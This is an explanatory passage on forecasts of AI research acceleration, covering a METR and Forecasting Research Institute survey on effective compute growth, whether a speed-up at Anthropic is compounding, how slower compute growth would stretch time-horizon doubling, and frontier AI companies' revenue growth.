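In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) how likely it was that growth in effective compute would accelerate threefold by 2029. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were additional computation. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. To compare models, respondents were asked to imagine a panel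 of experts judging how much economic value each one offers. METR's assessment of Anthropic uses benchmark scores instead, so its range of 1.3 to 3 does not resolve the question, but it makes 8% look low with more than two years left.

### A step or a feedback loop

The forecasts for 2027 depend mainly on whether the speed-up at Anthropic was a single step or is compounding. Globaia compares the two cases using figures from the AI 2027 team. If the pace stays at about twice its old level, 2027 will bring two years' worth of progress at the old pace. If each gain speeds up the next, the team's model gives four to five years' worth.

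A group writing for the publication Scheme points out that METR's report fits both readings. They consider it possible that the jump came from one larger training run and that the lasting speed-up is only 1.2 to 1.5 times, which would put superintelligence at around 2030. However, METR is confident that training computation did not grow faster, which counts against this. METR also saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. But its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and Anthropic removed the details that would let others judge.

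Slower growth in computation could also slow progress. In an AI Engineer talk, Joel Becker of METR considers what would happen if that growth slowed around 2028 and capability depended on it proportionally. Halving the growth rate would then double the time the horizon takes to double. For example, going from 16 hours to a month of work (about 167 hours) takes 3.4 doublings, which is 13.5 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 27 months if it doubles every eight.

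Whether developers can keep buying more computation depends partly on what they earn. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's revenue from Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. He attributes the faster growth largely to a shift in revenue share from OpenAI, which had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year, to Anthropic, which had been growing about 10-fold.

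That shift cannot account for the whole increase. Anthropic did not yet have most of the revenue when Todd wrote. Even if it had started the year with half, the total would have grown only 7-fold if OpenAI's revenue grew 4-fold and Anthropic's 10-fold. At least one of the two must have sped up, unless a few good months made the annual rate look higher than it was.
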